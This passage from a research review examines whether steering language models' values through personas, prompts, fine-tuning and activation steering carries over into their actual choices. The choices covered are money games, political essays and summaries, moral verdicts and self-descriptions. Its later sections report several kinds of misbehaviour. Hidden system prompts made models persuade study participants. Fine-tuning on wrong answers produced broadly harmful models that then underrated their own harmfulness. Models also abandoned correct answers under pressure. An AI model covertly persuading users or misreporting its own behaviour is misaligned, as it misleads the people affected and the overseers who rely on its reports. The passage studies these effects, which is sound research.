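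Horton and colleagues also tested whether the personas could predict people's choices in other games. They found the mixture of personas that best matched people's choices in six dictator games, then applied it to games in which another player moves first. The mixture's average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas. The new games were somewhat different, but they still involved choosing between listed payoffs.

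In their public goods game, Huynh and colleagues gave models selfish or cooperative personalities. Selfish players almost never contributed (0% of the time for GPT-4o, about 1% for Mistral Large and about 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku). The cooperative personality had a less uniform effect. Some players kept contributing while others in the same group stopped, and GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese. A selfish personality nearly determines the choice, because keeping the points always earns the individual more, but a cooperative one doesn't specify whether to keep contributing when others stop.

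Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, used descriptions of character. They wrote one prompt for each end of a personality trait, then combined the word probabilities that the model produced under the two:

score = *P*(high) + *λ*[*P*(high) − *P*(low)]

The model picks its next word according to these scores, so raising *λ* pushes its text toward the high end of the trait. At each setting, the model had $100 to share with a coworker. The amount it gave correlated .74 with *λ* for honesty-humility, .49 for agreeableness and −.03 for emotionality, the same order as in human studies.

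This is the best comparison of different wordings, because the method and the game stayed the same. The honesty prompt described someone who never takes advantage of others and has no interest in a lavish lifestyle, which comes close to advice on dividing money. Emotionality has no obvious connection to the split and had no effect. But the correlations measure only how consistently giving rose with *λ*, not by how much.

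*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) gave models the profiles of 1,000 real people and had them play the ultimatum game. Each profile listed age, gender, country and 21 measured economic traits, such as altruism and dislike of having less than others. Models without a profile accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins out of 100, while models with one rejected unfair offers more often, as people do. The profiles brought GPT-4o's responses to offers 69% closer to people's, but its own offers only 18% closer.

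A measure of how much a model dislikes having less is very closely related to the decision a responder makes. A proposer also has to guess what the other player will accept, and the traits don't determine that guess. However, Kitadai and colleagues compared whole populations, so we can't tell from their figures whether a model with a more altruistic profile offered more.

Demographic descriptions are at the far end. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, including a warm, meticulous 54-year-old secretary with an "occasional competitive streak". They report that these personas had a limited effect on the split, and that the effect was weaker and less reliable in newer models. They had rated the characters for risk tolerance, not generosity, and nothing in the secretary's profile indicates how she would divide $510.

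Across these studies, the effect seems to shrink as the prompt's wording becomes less directly about how to divide the money. This pattern is rough, because the studies used different models, games and measures, but it fits the compatibility principle. The weak effect of demographic labels is little evidence about transfer because, like the PersonaHub characters in the previous section, the labels assigned no particular value.

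### Large changes without an assigned value

Prompts unrelated to generosity can also change the split. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models with eight system prompts, four from real products and four that were empty or very short. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator task and ran each one ten times.

Most splits were even, and the short system prompts made little difference. The longer prompt from DeepSeek's product made several models much more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Claude's product prompt had no significant effect. The share Gemini kept also varied widely across the neutral rewordings, and it was far more generous when the researchers wrote "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

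A researcher who tests a steering prompt with a single wording could easily mistake the effect of that wording for the effect of the value. A fair test would use several neutral wordings and compare the steered model with one given an unrelated prompt of similar length.

When Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency exchange, models kept more for themselves. The researchers also report that control vectors, a form of activation steering that works without changing the prompt, reliably moved models toward keeping more. The effects depended on the task, however, and steering was less consistent when models had to decide which job offers to accept over time.

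### Predicting games from simpler choices

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, comes closest to measuring both a steered model's preferences and how it plays games. The researchers gave three models 15 sets of one-off choices, such as how to split money with someone else or whether to spend it on retiring pollution permits. In separate conversations, the models played three games with a scripted partner: a public goods game, a game in which contributions could avert a shared loss, and a game about using a common resource without exhausting it.

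The researchers described preferences in both settings with one formula. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*

*X* is the model's money, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* give the importance of money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that applies to the partner's money. The researchers also estimated how often a model chose at random, repeated itself or failed to plan ahead, to avoid mistaking these habits for preferences.

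Without a persona, the models' one-off choices implied an *a* of about one half, while their play implied an *a* near zero. If each token paid into a common pool returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and only money matters, a model with an *a* of one half contributes, because it values contributing a token at 0.6 and keeping it at 0.5. If *a* is zero, the model keeps the token, because keeping it is worth 1 and contributing it is worth 0.4.

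The researchers then used the one-off choices to predict the last round of each game. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games, most clearly Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in the public goods game. Poor planning can't explain this, because there are no later rounds to plan for. Several of the one-off tasks closely resembled the dictator game, and a model that shares fairly in that game may still contribute little to a common pool.

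Personas changed both kinds of behaviour. The researchers wrote 24 sets of priorities in ordinary language, without giving the models numbers to apply. The table shows the average estimate for each concern when the prompt gave it no weight and when the prompt gave it full weight. If the models followed the prompts perfectly, each estimate would rise from 0 to 1.

| Concern | One-off choices | Games |
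|---|---|---|
| The partner's money, as a share of concern for money | .01 to .96 | .05 to .93 |
| The environment | .21 to .95 | .03 to .76 |
| Money, whoever receives it | .02 to .63 | .09 to .98 |

Concern for the partner's money rose by .95 in the one-off choices and by .88 in the games, so about 92% of the change carried over. The transfer was strong even though the same models, without personas, showed a wide gap in this concern between the two settings.

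The assigned values transferred less well in other cases. Under the purely environmental prompts, the estimated weight on the environment was .99 in the game about averting a loss but only .42 in the game about a common resource. Intermediate weights were also hard to set. Prompts that called for a weight of one third on money produced an estimate of .47 in the games, and prompts that called for one half produced .48. A developer could therefore steer these models toward one overriding concern much more reliably than toward a particular balance of concerns.

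Models' play in one game generally predicted their play in another better than their one-off choices did, especially for the weights on money and the environment. But the researchers used only one wording for each persona and each game, and they told the models the partner's rule in advance. Different wording or a less predictable partner might weaken the result.

The one-off tasks were also choices, so the study doesn't show whether a questionnaire would have predicted how the models played. Yeh and colleagues gave steered models a personality questionnaire, and the target level of agreeableness correlated .70 with the models' answers. But their questionnaire prompts included sample answers, while their dictator game prompts described a character, so the two results don't come from the same steered model. None of these experiments gave one steered model both a values questionnaire and a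 money game.

### Familiar games and imaginary money

These games appear many times in models' training data, and models neither gain nor lose anything by playing them. A critic could therefore say that the models are repeating textbook answers or acting out a role.

Some evidence suggests that both models were reciting arguments from discussions of the ultimatum game, which is better known. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons, Phi 4 justified giving 40% by writing that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3, which offered nothing or almost nothing, wrote that it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Acceptance doesn't matter to a dictator, who in this version keeps the whole sum if the other player refuses.

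Models kept more in the disguised version, but the disguise hid the social setting as well as the game. The result therefore can't show whether their fairness depends on recognising the game or on having a person to be fair to.

Memorized results don't fully explain the models' answers, however. Horton and colleagues found that models without personas chose very differently from the people in the original experiment, even though its results were almost certainly in their training data. The researchers also reworded another well-known study, about whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They changed the product and the setting, and asked GPT-4 for versions designed to overturn the result. Models with left-wing personas still never judged the price rises fairer than models with right-wing personas did.

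Familiarity with a game also can't by itself explain why one model divides money differently under two personas, because the game is the same for both. The model may have learned how selfish and fair characters usually play, in which case it is role-playing competently. That may be enough for someone who only needs the model to behave in a certain way, provided the role-play extends to tasks the model hasn't seen before.

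The lack of real stakes is a harder objection to answer. People tend to give away a smaller share as the sum grows, but the models that Cook and colleagues tested gave about the same share whatever the amount. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash became more generous with larger sums. How a model splits hypothetical money shows whose payoff it favours, but not what it would sacrifice.

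In many products, such as assistants that approve refunds or recommend budgets, the model handles other people's money rather than giving up its own. Cook and colleagues tested a version of the dictator game that is closer to this, in which the model advised the player who held the money. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1%. When the researchers described the same player in the third person and asked the model to take that role, it gave about 44%, so this model's generosity as a dictator was a very poor guide to its financial advice.

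## Does political steering carry into essays, summaries and advice?

Steering looks easy on political tests, where a one-sentence prompt can move a model across most of the scale. But people rarely ask a chatbot to take one. They ask it to draft a speech, summarize an article or explain a proposal they are about to vote on. Steering's effect on this work is harder to measure than its effect on how a model divides $100, because someone has to judge the politics of the text.

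### Moving the test score

Researchers often shift a model's stated politics by describing a person for it to imitate. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used 200,000 invented persona descriptions, some with explicit ideological cues, and found that larger models moved further on the Political Compass Test. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested seven commercial models with twelve political framings of varying intensity.

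Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, wrote personas for the four corners and the centre of the political compass and gave them to eight openly available models. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 without a persona, −7.4 with a Marxist persona and +6.9 with a free-market persona.

Each result is an average over 300 combinations of language, wording and answer order, because these also affect the score. For example, a model that always picked the first option would score +4.4 toward authoritarianism.

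Even a careful average can hide what the steering did. Under the centrist persona, Gemma 3 27B answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" to 21% of the economic questions, down from 61%. But 64% of its answers still pointed left, compared with 71% before, so the prompt mostly softened the model's opinions without changing which side they were on. The authoritarian-left persona worked on the economic questions but not the social ones. Across all models except the smallest, which answered more or less at random, 74% of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of the social answers pointed toward authoritarianism, where chance is 50%.

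### From test answers to labels

Debevc and colleagues also tested political personas on practical tasks, which comes close to testing transfer. The models read 13,320 texts and judged whether each was hate speech against a particular group, such as Muslims, women or Christians. They also judged whether each of 30 debate topics was worded positively or negatively toward its subject.

The personas changed the hate-speech judgments only modestly. The persona's politics, its wording and the surrounding context each changed the average probability of a "hate speech" label by between .02 and .14, on a scale from 0 to 1. These effects were statistically clear, but the choice of model and the group the text targeted mattered more. On the debate topics, models agreed best with the reference labels when they had no persona or a centrist one.

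The personas may still have made moderation politically biased, because the spread comes from an average over all ten target groups, where opposite changes could cancel out. If a right-wing persona made a model stricter about insults to Christians and more lenient about insults to Muslims, the average might barely change. Labelling also differs from writing because each text has a reference answer that a competent model should give whatever its persona.

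### Short answers in the model's own words

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' multiple-choice answers with their written ones on ten disputed topics, including immigration, gun control and the war in Ukraine. They used questions for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and limited written answers to 50 words. Three of the ten models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the side it supported, without being told which model had written it.

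In the seven openly available models, scores from multiple-choice tests and from writing correlated at .58 and fell on the same side in 71% of matched cases. A multiple-choice test therefore gives only a rough idea of what a model will write. Some of the matches would occur by chance in any model that leans the same way on most topics.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues then changed the questions. In one experiment they replaced only the politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". In another they built an assumption into the question, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" Users who write like this may not intend to steer the model, but the results show whether the same wording shifts both kinds of answer. The table gives the average difference between questions that favour opposite sides, in points on the five-point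 scale.

| What differed | Models | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms | Seven open | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Loaded terms | Three commercial | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Built-in assumptions | Seven open | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Built-in assumptions | Three commercial | 0.66 | 1.22 |

About 60% of the effect of loaded terms carried over into written answers. The models that changed most on the multiple-choice questions also tended to change most in writing (a correlation of .76 across the ten models). With built-in assumptions, the models that changed most in multiple choice tended to change least in writing (a correlation of −.59), though with ten models this could be chance. Mistral Large moved by only 0.59 in multiple choice but by 2.21 in writing.

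The question format explains some of this. The model could reject the claim that immigration depresses wages in multiple choice, but the writing prompt asked *how* immigration depresses wages, and a direct answer has to explain the claim. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the written scores may partly reflect this willingness to go along with the question. But the user still gets a one-sided paragraph, which a multiple-choice test would have done little to predict.

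When the models were told that the user was liberal instead of conservative, their answers moved between 0.6 and 1.5 points to the left. The experiment used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether the same model would also write a different essay for each user.

### A realistic test of essays

Fifty words is short for an essay, and people don't usually ask chatbots election-survey questions. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, a writing test based on real requests. They started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots and narrowed them down to 8,700 that asked for help writing about a political issue. Annotators replaced the issue with a blank and removed any words that favoured a side, but kept everything else, including spelling mistakes such as "poeem". This left 3,916 templates for anything from an academic paper to a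 chaotic rap. The researchers combined these with 212 issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to make about 2.5 million prompts.

A language model then rated each response on a scale from "only pro" through neutral to "only con". Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on which side a text took, and most of its errors were confusions between "only" and "mostly".

Röttger and colleagues said a model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral wording fell in the same category. All eight models had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and it consistently took a side on 111 of those. Some of these stances are what most people would want, such as opposition to domestic violence, but most of the issues are contested.

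This design would work well for testing political steering. A researcher could run the neutral prompts with and without steering and compare the share of texts on each side. Using a thousand templates follows the same logic as combining measurements of many acts in psychology. Röttger and colleagues also report that steering can produce any stance on most issues, but that strong default stances are harder to overcome. A test would therefore need to tell the model directly to take each side of each issue, to show on which issues its essays can change.

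### Slant without an opinion

A stance score works well for an essay that argues a case, but a summary can favour a side without arguing anything, because it has to leave out most of the article. Suppose two models summarise an article about a city council's vote to limit rent increases. The article includes two facts that supporters would cite and two that opponents would cite.

*Version A:* The council voted 7–4 to limit rent increases to 3% a year. Rents have risen 22% in three years, and a tenants' group says 4,000 households could face eviction.

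*Version B:* The council voted 7–4 to limit rent increases to 3% a year. Building permits fell 30% after a nearby city set a similar limit, and landlords say repair costs are rising 6% a year.

Both versions are accurate and avoid opinions and loaded words. But readers of version A learn why the city might need the limit, while readers of version B learn why it might do harm. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) mentions a collection of news articles annotated to separate lexical bias, in the wording, from informational bias, in the choice of facts. Calling the vote "relief for struggling tenants" or "a crackdown on landlords" would add lexical bias to the informational bias already there.

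One simple way to score the choice of facts is to compare the summary with its source:

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *c*) − *P* / (*P* + *C*)

Here *p* and *c* are the numbers of facts in the summary that favour and oppose the measure, and *P* and *C* are the corresponding numbers in the article. A value of zero means the summary keeps the article's balance.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
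| Stated opinion | None | None |
| Loaded words | None | None |
| Facts for the limit, out of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Facts against the limit, out of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *S* | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The score treats every fact as equally important. It needs several annotators, because people with different politics may disagree about which side a fact helps. It also requires the original article, because someone who sees only version A can't know that the article mentioned building permits.

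A single summary is also weak evidence, since any short summary omits something. Repeated runs would show the effect of steering. If an unsteered model mentions the building permits in 70 of 100 summaries and the steered model mentions them in 30 of 100, steering has changed which facts the model includes, even if all 200 summaries sound neutral.

### Summaries written to order

Kennedy and colleagues had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens each. They asked for four versions: faithful to the article, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary as left, centre or right. For five of the models, the table gives the share of summaries that received the label the prompt asked for.

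| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 89% | 7% |

When a summary missed its target, Gemini 3 Pro usually labelled it as centre and rarely as the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about partisan language, though their experiment doesn't test this.

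The experiment is useful as a positive control, but it doesn't measure transfer from an opinion test, because the summary prompt itself specified the slant. Grok 4 can clearly write a slanted summary that this judge recognises, so it would be meaningful if a persona changed its opinion-test score but not its summaries. The same result would mean very little for Qwen 3 14B, because even a direct instruction to slant the summary seldom had a visible effect.

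Some of Qwen's "centrist" summaries may have been slanted in ways that the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, missed. It saw each summary without the article, so it could not detect what the summary had left out. It would probably have labelled versions A and B of the rent story as centrist. In another part of the study, where it labelled full articles, its agreement with the reference labels was only .21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it used the centre label too often.

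### Informing people and arguing with them

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, later revised with newer models) compares models' survey answers with their replies to questions from real users. On questions from a large survey of American voters, every model tested gave answers that placed it on the Democratic side. The researchers also put political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models and had three other language models judge the replies. On the 883 questions with usable judgments, the judges rated between 64% and 80% of replies neutral, depending on the model.

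Some of this difference comes from the format, since the survey accepted only answers such as "support" or "oppose", while a reply to a user can lay out both sides. Survey results were also a limited guide to which model would lean furthest in the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the three most conservative models on the survey, but its conversational replies leaned slightly further left than DeepSeek V4 Flash's and clearly further left than Grok 4.1 Fast's. The judges often disagreed with one another, so small differences between models are unreliable.

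Aldahoul and colleagues also tested whether a model's politics influence the people who talk to it. They recruited 1,523 Americans to consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, some participants talked with a model for three minutes before saying whether they supported the proposal. The researchers chose models whose survey answers on that topic were relatively conservative or liberal. In some conversations, a system prompt hidden from participants told the model to argue for its side. In others, the same model was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

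Models that argued for a side shifted participants' answers toward it by 10.6 percentage points more than models that behaved naturally. Conversations with the models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. On some topics, chosen at random for each participant, people either talked to a model that presented both sides or had no conversation. Their answers were about the same in these two conditions.

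A model's position on a survey did not predict whether it would influence anyone. The natural condition may have been a weak test of this, because most of the models lean left and the "conservative" ones were sometimes only less liberal than the others. Participants also answered immediately after one short conversation. Consulting the same assistant for months might affect someone differently.

The 10.6 points come from models that were directly told to argue, which is a much more specific instruction than a political persona. Aldahoul and colleagues didn't give the models a survey under the same prompt, so the experiment can't show how far a change in a model's survey answers carries over into conversation. It does show that a model can change some people's answers in three minutes, so a researcher could use the same design to test a model steered by a persona.

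These conversations are close to policy advice, since the participants had to take a position afterwards. A stricter test could use voting advice, with a simulated user describing their priorities and asking which of two candidates' programmes fits them better. The right answer depends on the user's priorities and not on the model's politics, so if a left-wing persona changed the recommendation for the same user, the steering would have biased the advice.

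### When an even summary is the right result

One objection to treating every lack of transfer as a failure is that a user who asks for a summary wants to know what the article contains. A model that calls itself a socialist on a political test but summarises a budget fairly is doing its job, as a good reporter does regardless of how they vote. On this view, it is good that steering has only modest effects on hate-speech labels.

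The objection is persuasive for tasks where the source or the user determines what a good answer is, which includes most summaries and much advice. It is weaker for open-ended writing, such as a blog post about rent limits, where the user supplies no article to be faithful to and the model has to decide what to include. A campaign that has steered its assistant toward its own programme will reasonably expect the blog post to reflect that programme.

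The objection also doesn't help a developer who is trying to remove a slant. The centrist persona made Gemma 3 27B's answers milder without moving most of them to the other side. If a newspaper added a centrist prompt and the same thing happened in its summaries, the language would become more cautious but the choice of facts would stay the same. The model's test score might still move toward zero, so the newspaper could detect the remaining slant only by comparing the summaries with the articles.

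## Does training on questionnaire answers change decisions?

Most of the steering in the last three sections came from prompts, which stay in the conversation and can influence a model's answers and its work separately. Fine-tuning on survey answers leaves no instruction in the conversation. If a model trained only on ratings then judges real disputes differently, the training has changed something that its judgments also depend on. Nie and colleagues tested whether this happens. Other researchers have done the reverse, training models on choices and then asking them to describe themselves.

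### Lowering one value

Nie and colleagues used the survey statements described in section 1, such as "I am always eager to set high standards and work diligently to meet ..." for achievement. They worked with three small, openly available models: Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. (7B means 7 billion parameters, the adjustable quantities inside a model.) For each of the ten values, they trained a separate copy of each model to lower only its ratings of that value.

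They also trained a control copy on the same questions with unaltered ratings. Long training on single-digit answers might itself change a model's judgments, and comparing the other copies with the control removes that effect.

The training changed the models' stated values as intended. On descriptions the models had not seen, ratings of the value that training was meant to lower fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

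### From ratings to verdicts

Each copy then judged Reddit posts in which the value it had learned to rate low was at stake. GPT-4o had already labelled each post with the central value in the dispute and the verdicts to expect from someone who cares a lot about that value and from someone who cares little. Two people checked 290 of the labels and rated them, on average, 4.1 out of 5 for the value and 4.4 for the verdicts. The labels are therefore reasonable, but many of the disputes have more than one plausible reading.

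The models did not write their verdicts. Nie and colleagues calculated the probability that a model gave to each of three labels: the writer is in the wrong, the writer is not in the wrong, or neutral. They then scored the change from the control copy:

gain = Δ*p*(low) − Δ*p*(high) + ½Δ*p*(other)

Here "low" is the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, "high" is the verdict expected from someone who cares a lot, and "other" is the remaining label.

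For the earlier post about refusing a friend a large loan, the control copy might give 60% to "not in the wrong", 30% to "in the wrong" and 10% to neutral. After training to lower security, the figures might be 50%, 40% and 10%. The gain would be 10 + 10 + 0 = 20%, although only ten percentage points moved, because the score counts both the drop in one answer and the rise in another. Its maximum is therefore 200%.

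| Lowered value | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Security | 500 | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Power | 243 | −0.9% (not significant) | 7.4% | 5.4% (not significant) |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
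| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

Training on ratings alone changed the models' judgments, and for five of the seven values it did so in all three models. But the average changes were modest, about 2.5, 5 and 9 percentage points if all the probability moved directly from one verdict to its opposite. Qwen3's average depends heavily on the security value. Without it, the average would be 9.5%, slightly below Llama's 10.2%.

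The change in ratings poorly predicted the change in verdicts. Qwen3's ratings of self-direction, security and conformity each fell by about 3 points, but the gains in its verdicts were 8.7%, 60.7% and −3.0%, respectively. A developer who saw only the ratings would have thought the training worked equally well for all three.

Nie and colleagues report each copy's verdicts only on posts about the value they had lowered in that copy. Testing the copy that had been made to value security less on posts about benevolence, for example, would show whether its judgments had changed only for posts about security or had become harsher or more lenient in general.

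Raising a value worked less well than lowering one. Training models to rate a value 6 moved the average verdict in the intended direction by only 0.6% for Falcon3, 3.6% for Llama and 2.1% for Qwen3. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room for an increase. This matters to a developer who wants to strengthen a value, because the main results come from weakening one.

### Why conformity failed

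Nie and colleagues suspected that conformity did not transfer well because of how its descriptions were worded. About 75% of them contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20% contained words of action, such as "choose", "pursue" or "support". For most of the values that transferred well, these proportions were roughly reversed.

To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions so that the speaker actively does something. Training on the new versions raised the gains from −3.6% to 3.6% for Falcon3, from −2.4% to 2.8% for Llama and from −3.0% to 2.0% for Qwen3. They also rewrote descriptions of three other values to make them less active. For example, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies" became a statement that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated. Transfer fell in every model, including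 from 14.6% to −11.8% for universalism in Qwen3.

The compatibility principle may explain this. A Reddit verdict is about something a person did, so it has more in common with a description of someone doing something than with a statement that a goal is important.

Wording probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Nearly half of the security and tradition descriptions combined also contained words from the restraint list, which includes "safe" and "secure", yet security still transferred in all three models and produced the largest gain in the table. The less active rewrites mostly turned actions into statements of importance, so they show that removing action weakens transfer, not that restraint does. The failure for conformity also depends partly on the half credit for the third label. Without it, Falcon3's gain is slightly positive even with the original descriptions, while the other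 two models' gains stay below zero.

### Other methods and a game

Nie and colleagues also tested two other steering methods with the same descriptions. Direct Preference Optimization produced average gains of 1.1% for Falcon3, −3.6% for Llama and 0.3% for Qwen3. Activation steering, tried at two places in the network, produced gains between −0.8% and 1.2%. Survey fine-tuning did better in every model. But they report the fall in ratings only for survey fine-tuning, so the other methods may have failed to change the models' stated values. In that case, the comparison shows which method steers more strongly but is weak evidence about which one transfers better to decisions.

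The researchers also tested the altered models in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. In each scene, the model reads a description and picks a numbered action, which affects what happens next. The model is instructed to complete as many "target achievements" as possible and maximise its points. The games also record ethical violations and how much power the player seeks.

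All three models trained to give achievement a low rating scored lower than the control, by 9.6 for Falcon3, 3.1 for Llama and 7.3 for Qwen3, and they committed fewer violations. Training models to give power a low rating had no consistent effect. Qwen3's game score rose by 6.6 while the other two models' scores fell, and Llama sought more power than before. Nie and colleagues note that their descriptions of power concern legitimate influence, wealth and reputation, whereas the games measure power-seeking and its harmful side effects.

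The achievement result is the closest this experiment comes to testing action, because the model makes a series of choices with consequences inside the game. But Nie and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores, and a model may score lower because it plays worse or follows its instructions less closely, not because it values success less. General tests of knowledge and mathematics showed only small losses after the training, so a collapse in ability is unlikely. As a positive control, Nie and colleagues could have told the control copy to ignore points and recorded how far its score fell.

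### Training on choices alone

If answers and choices have a common cause, training a model on choices should also change how it describes itself. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by training models on examples of a behaviour, such as preferring a risky lottery to a safe one, without describing the behaviour in words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a risk-trained model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

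In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiments on open models. After training, all of the answers about risk and more than 80% of those about code matched the trained behaviour. They then looked for a single steering direction that would make the untrained model produce the training examples. The direction they found changed the model's self-descriptions as much as training had. Directions from the wrong subject, such as a code direction used on a question about risk, produced a matching answer only 10% to 22% of the time.

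One small internal change can therefore affect both what a model chooses and how it describes itself. But the change may be shallow. For example, a direction that promotes anything related to risk would make a model pick the riskier lottery and also say "risk" when asked for a single word.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the test much harder to pass that way. They invented 100 shoppers, each choosing one kind of product. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. A random weight ω between −100 and 100 set the importance of each attribute, and the shopper took the option with the higher total

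*U* = *ω*₁*x*₁ + *ω*₂*x*₂ + … + *ω*₅*x*₅

where each *x* is the option's position on one attribute. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and noise −40, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo scoring .9 for height and .8 for noise gets 72 − 32 = 40. One scoring .5 and .1 gets 40 − 4 = 36, so he takes the first.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per shopper, without including the weights in the training data. In separate conversations, the models then made new choices and reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The researchers used the new choices to estimate the weights the models had applied, and compared these estimates with the reports.

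| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model's choices with the intended weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights with those in its choices | .54 | .50 |
| Untrained model's reports with those same choices | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports with choices, after extra training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

Because the weights were random, the models could not have used common sense to get the answers, and the untrained models' reports confirm this. The models received extra training on half of the shoppers and were tested on the other half. The extra training also improved their reports about new shoppers whose preferences they had never been trained on.

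These reports describe a fictional character's taste in condos, which is quite different from a model's own values. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open how the models produced the reports. Learning the choices might, as a side effect, have taught the models the matching description. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) stress this possibility and argue that current evidence doesn't establish that models monitor their own internal states.

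For someone who uses a questionnaire, the difference matters mainly when the model changes again. A stored description could go out of date, while one that the model derives from whatever drives its choices should change too. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models that had learned to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour.

### When the description and the behaviour separate

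Other models learn the choices without being able to describe them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the shopper experiment on five Qwen3 models. All five learned the choices well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, also began to report the weights it had learned. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports correlated negatively with the choices, which the researchers could not explain.

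Even the largest model learned to choose according to the intended weights long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated .82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only .25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to .92 and .83. Someone who tested only the choices would have seen a small improvement and missed the change in the reports.

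Atkinson and colleagues then added small sets of new weights to the early and late versions, trained each set on one new shopper, and estimated which weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the similarity between the two tasks was .34 in the models that reported accurately and .08 in those that didn't. The researchers also switched off all but the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the other. The accurate models needed one-eighth to one-twelfth as many groups of weights to recover the same share of the effect. The scores of the two sets of models overlap, so researchers can't yet use the method to tell whether any one model's report is reliable.

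How accurately a model reports its weights seems to depend on where it stores what it learns. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10 to 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports were much more accurate than when they trained all 40.

A model's self-description and behaviour can also change together in one round of training and then diverge in the next. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions and then on the correct answers. The wrong answers made the models broadly harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average harmfulness score rose from about .07 to .71, and their ratings of their own harmfulness rose from near zero to .62. Retraining on the correct answers lowered the self-ratings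 to .14, but the harmfulness score only to .43. The largest model recovered almost completely, while the two smaller ones remained much more harmful than they rated themselves. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies, so it measures what a model is capable of more than what it usually does. Even so, a developer who checked the retraining with a questionnaire would have approved two models that could still give harmful replies.

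Self-descriptions predict behaviour even less well when nobody has deliberately trained that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated .04 with their measured behaviour. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to .24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' own behaviour just as well (.28). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were mostly describing AI assistants in general.

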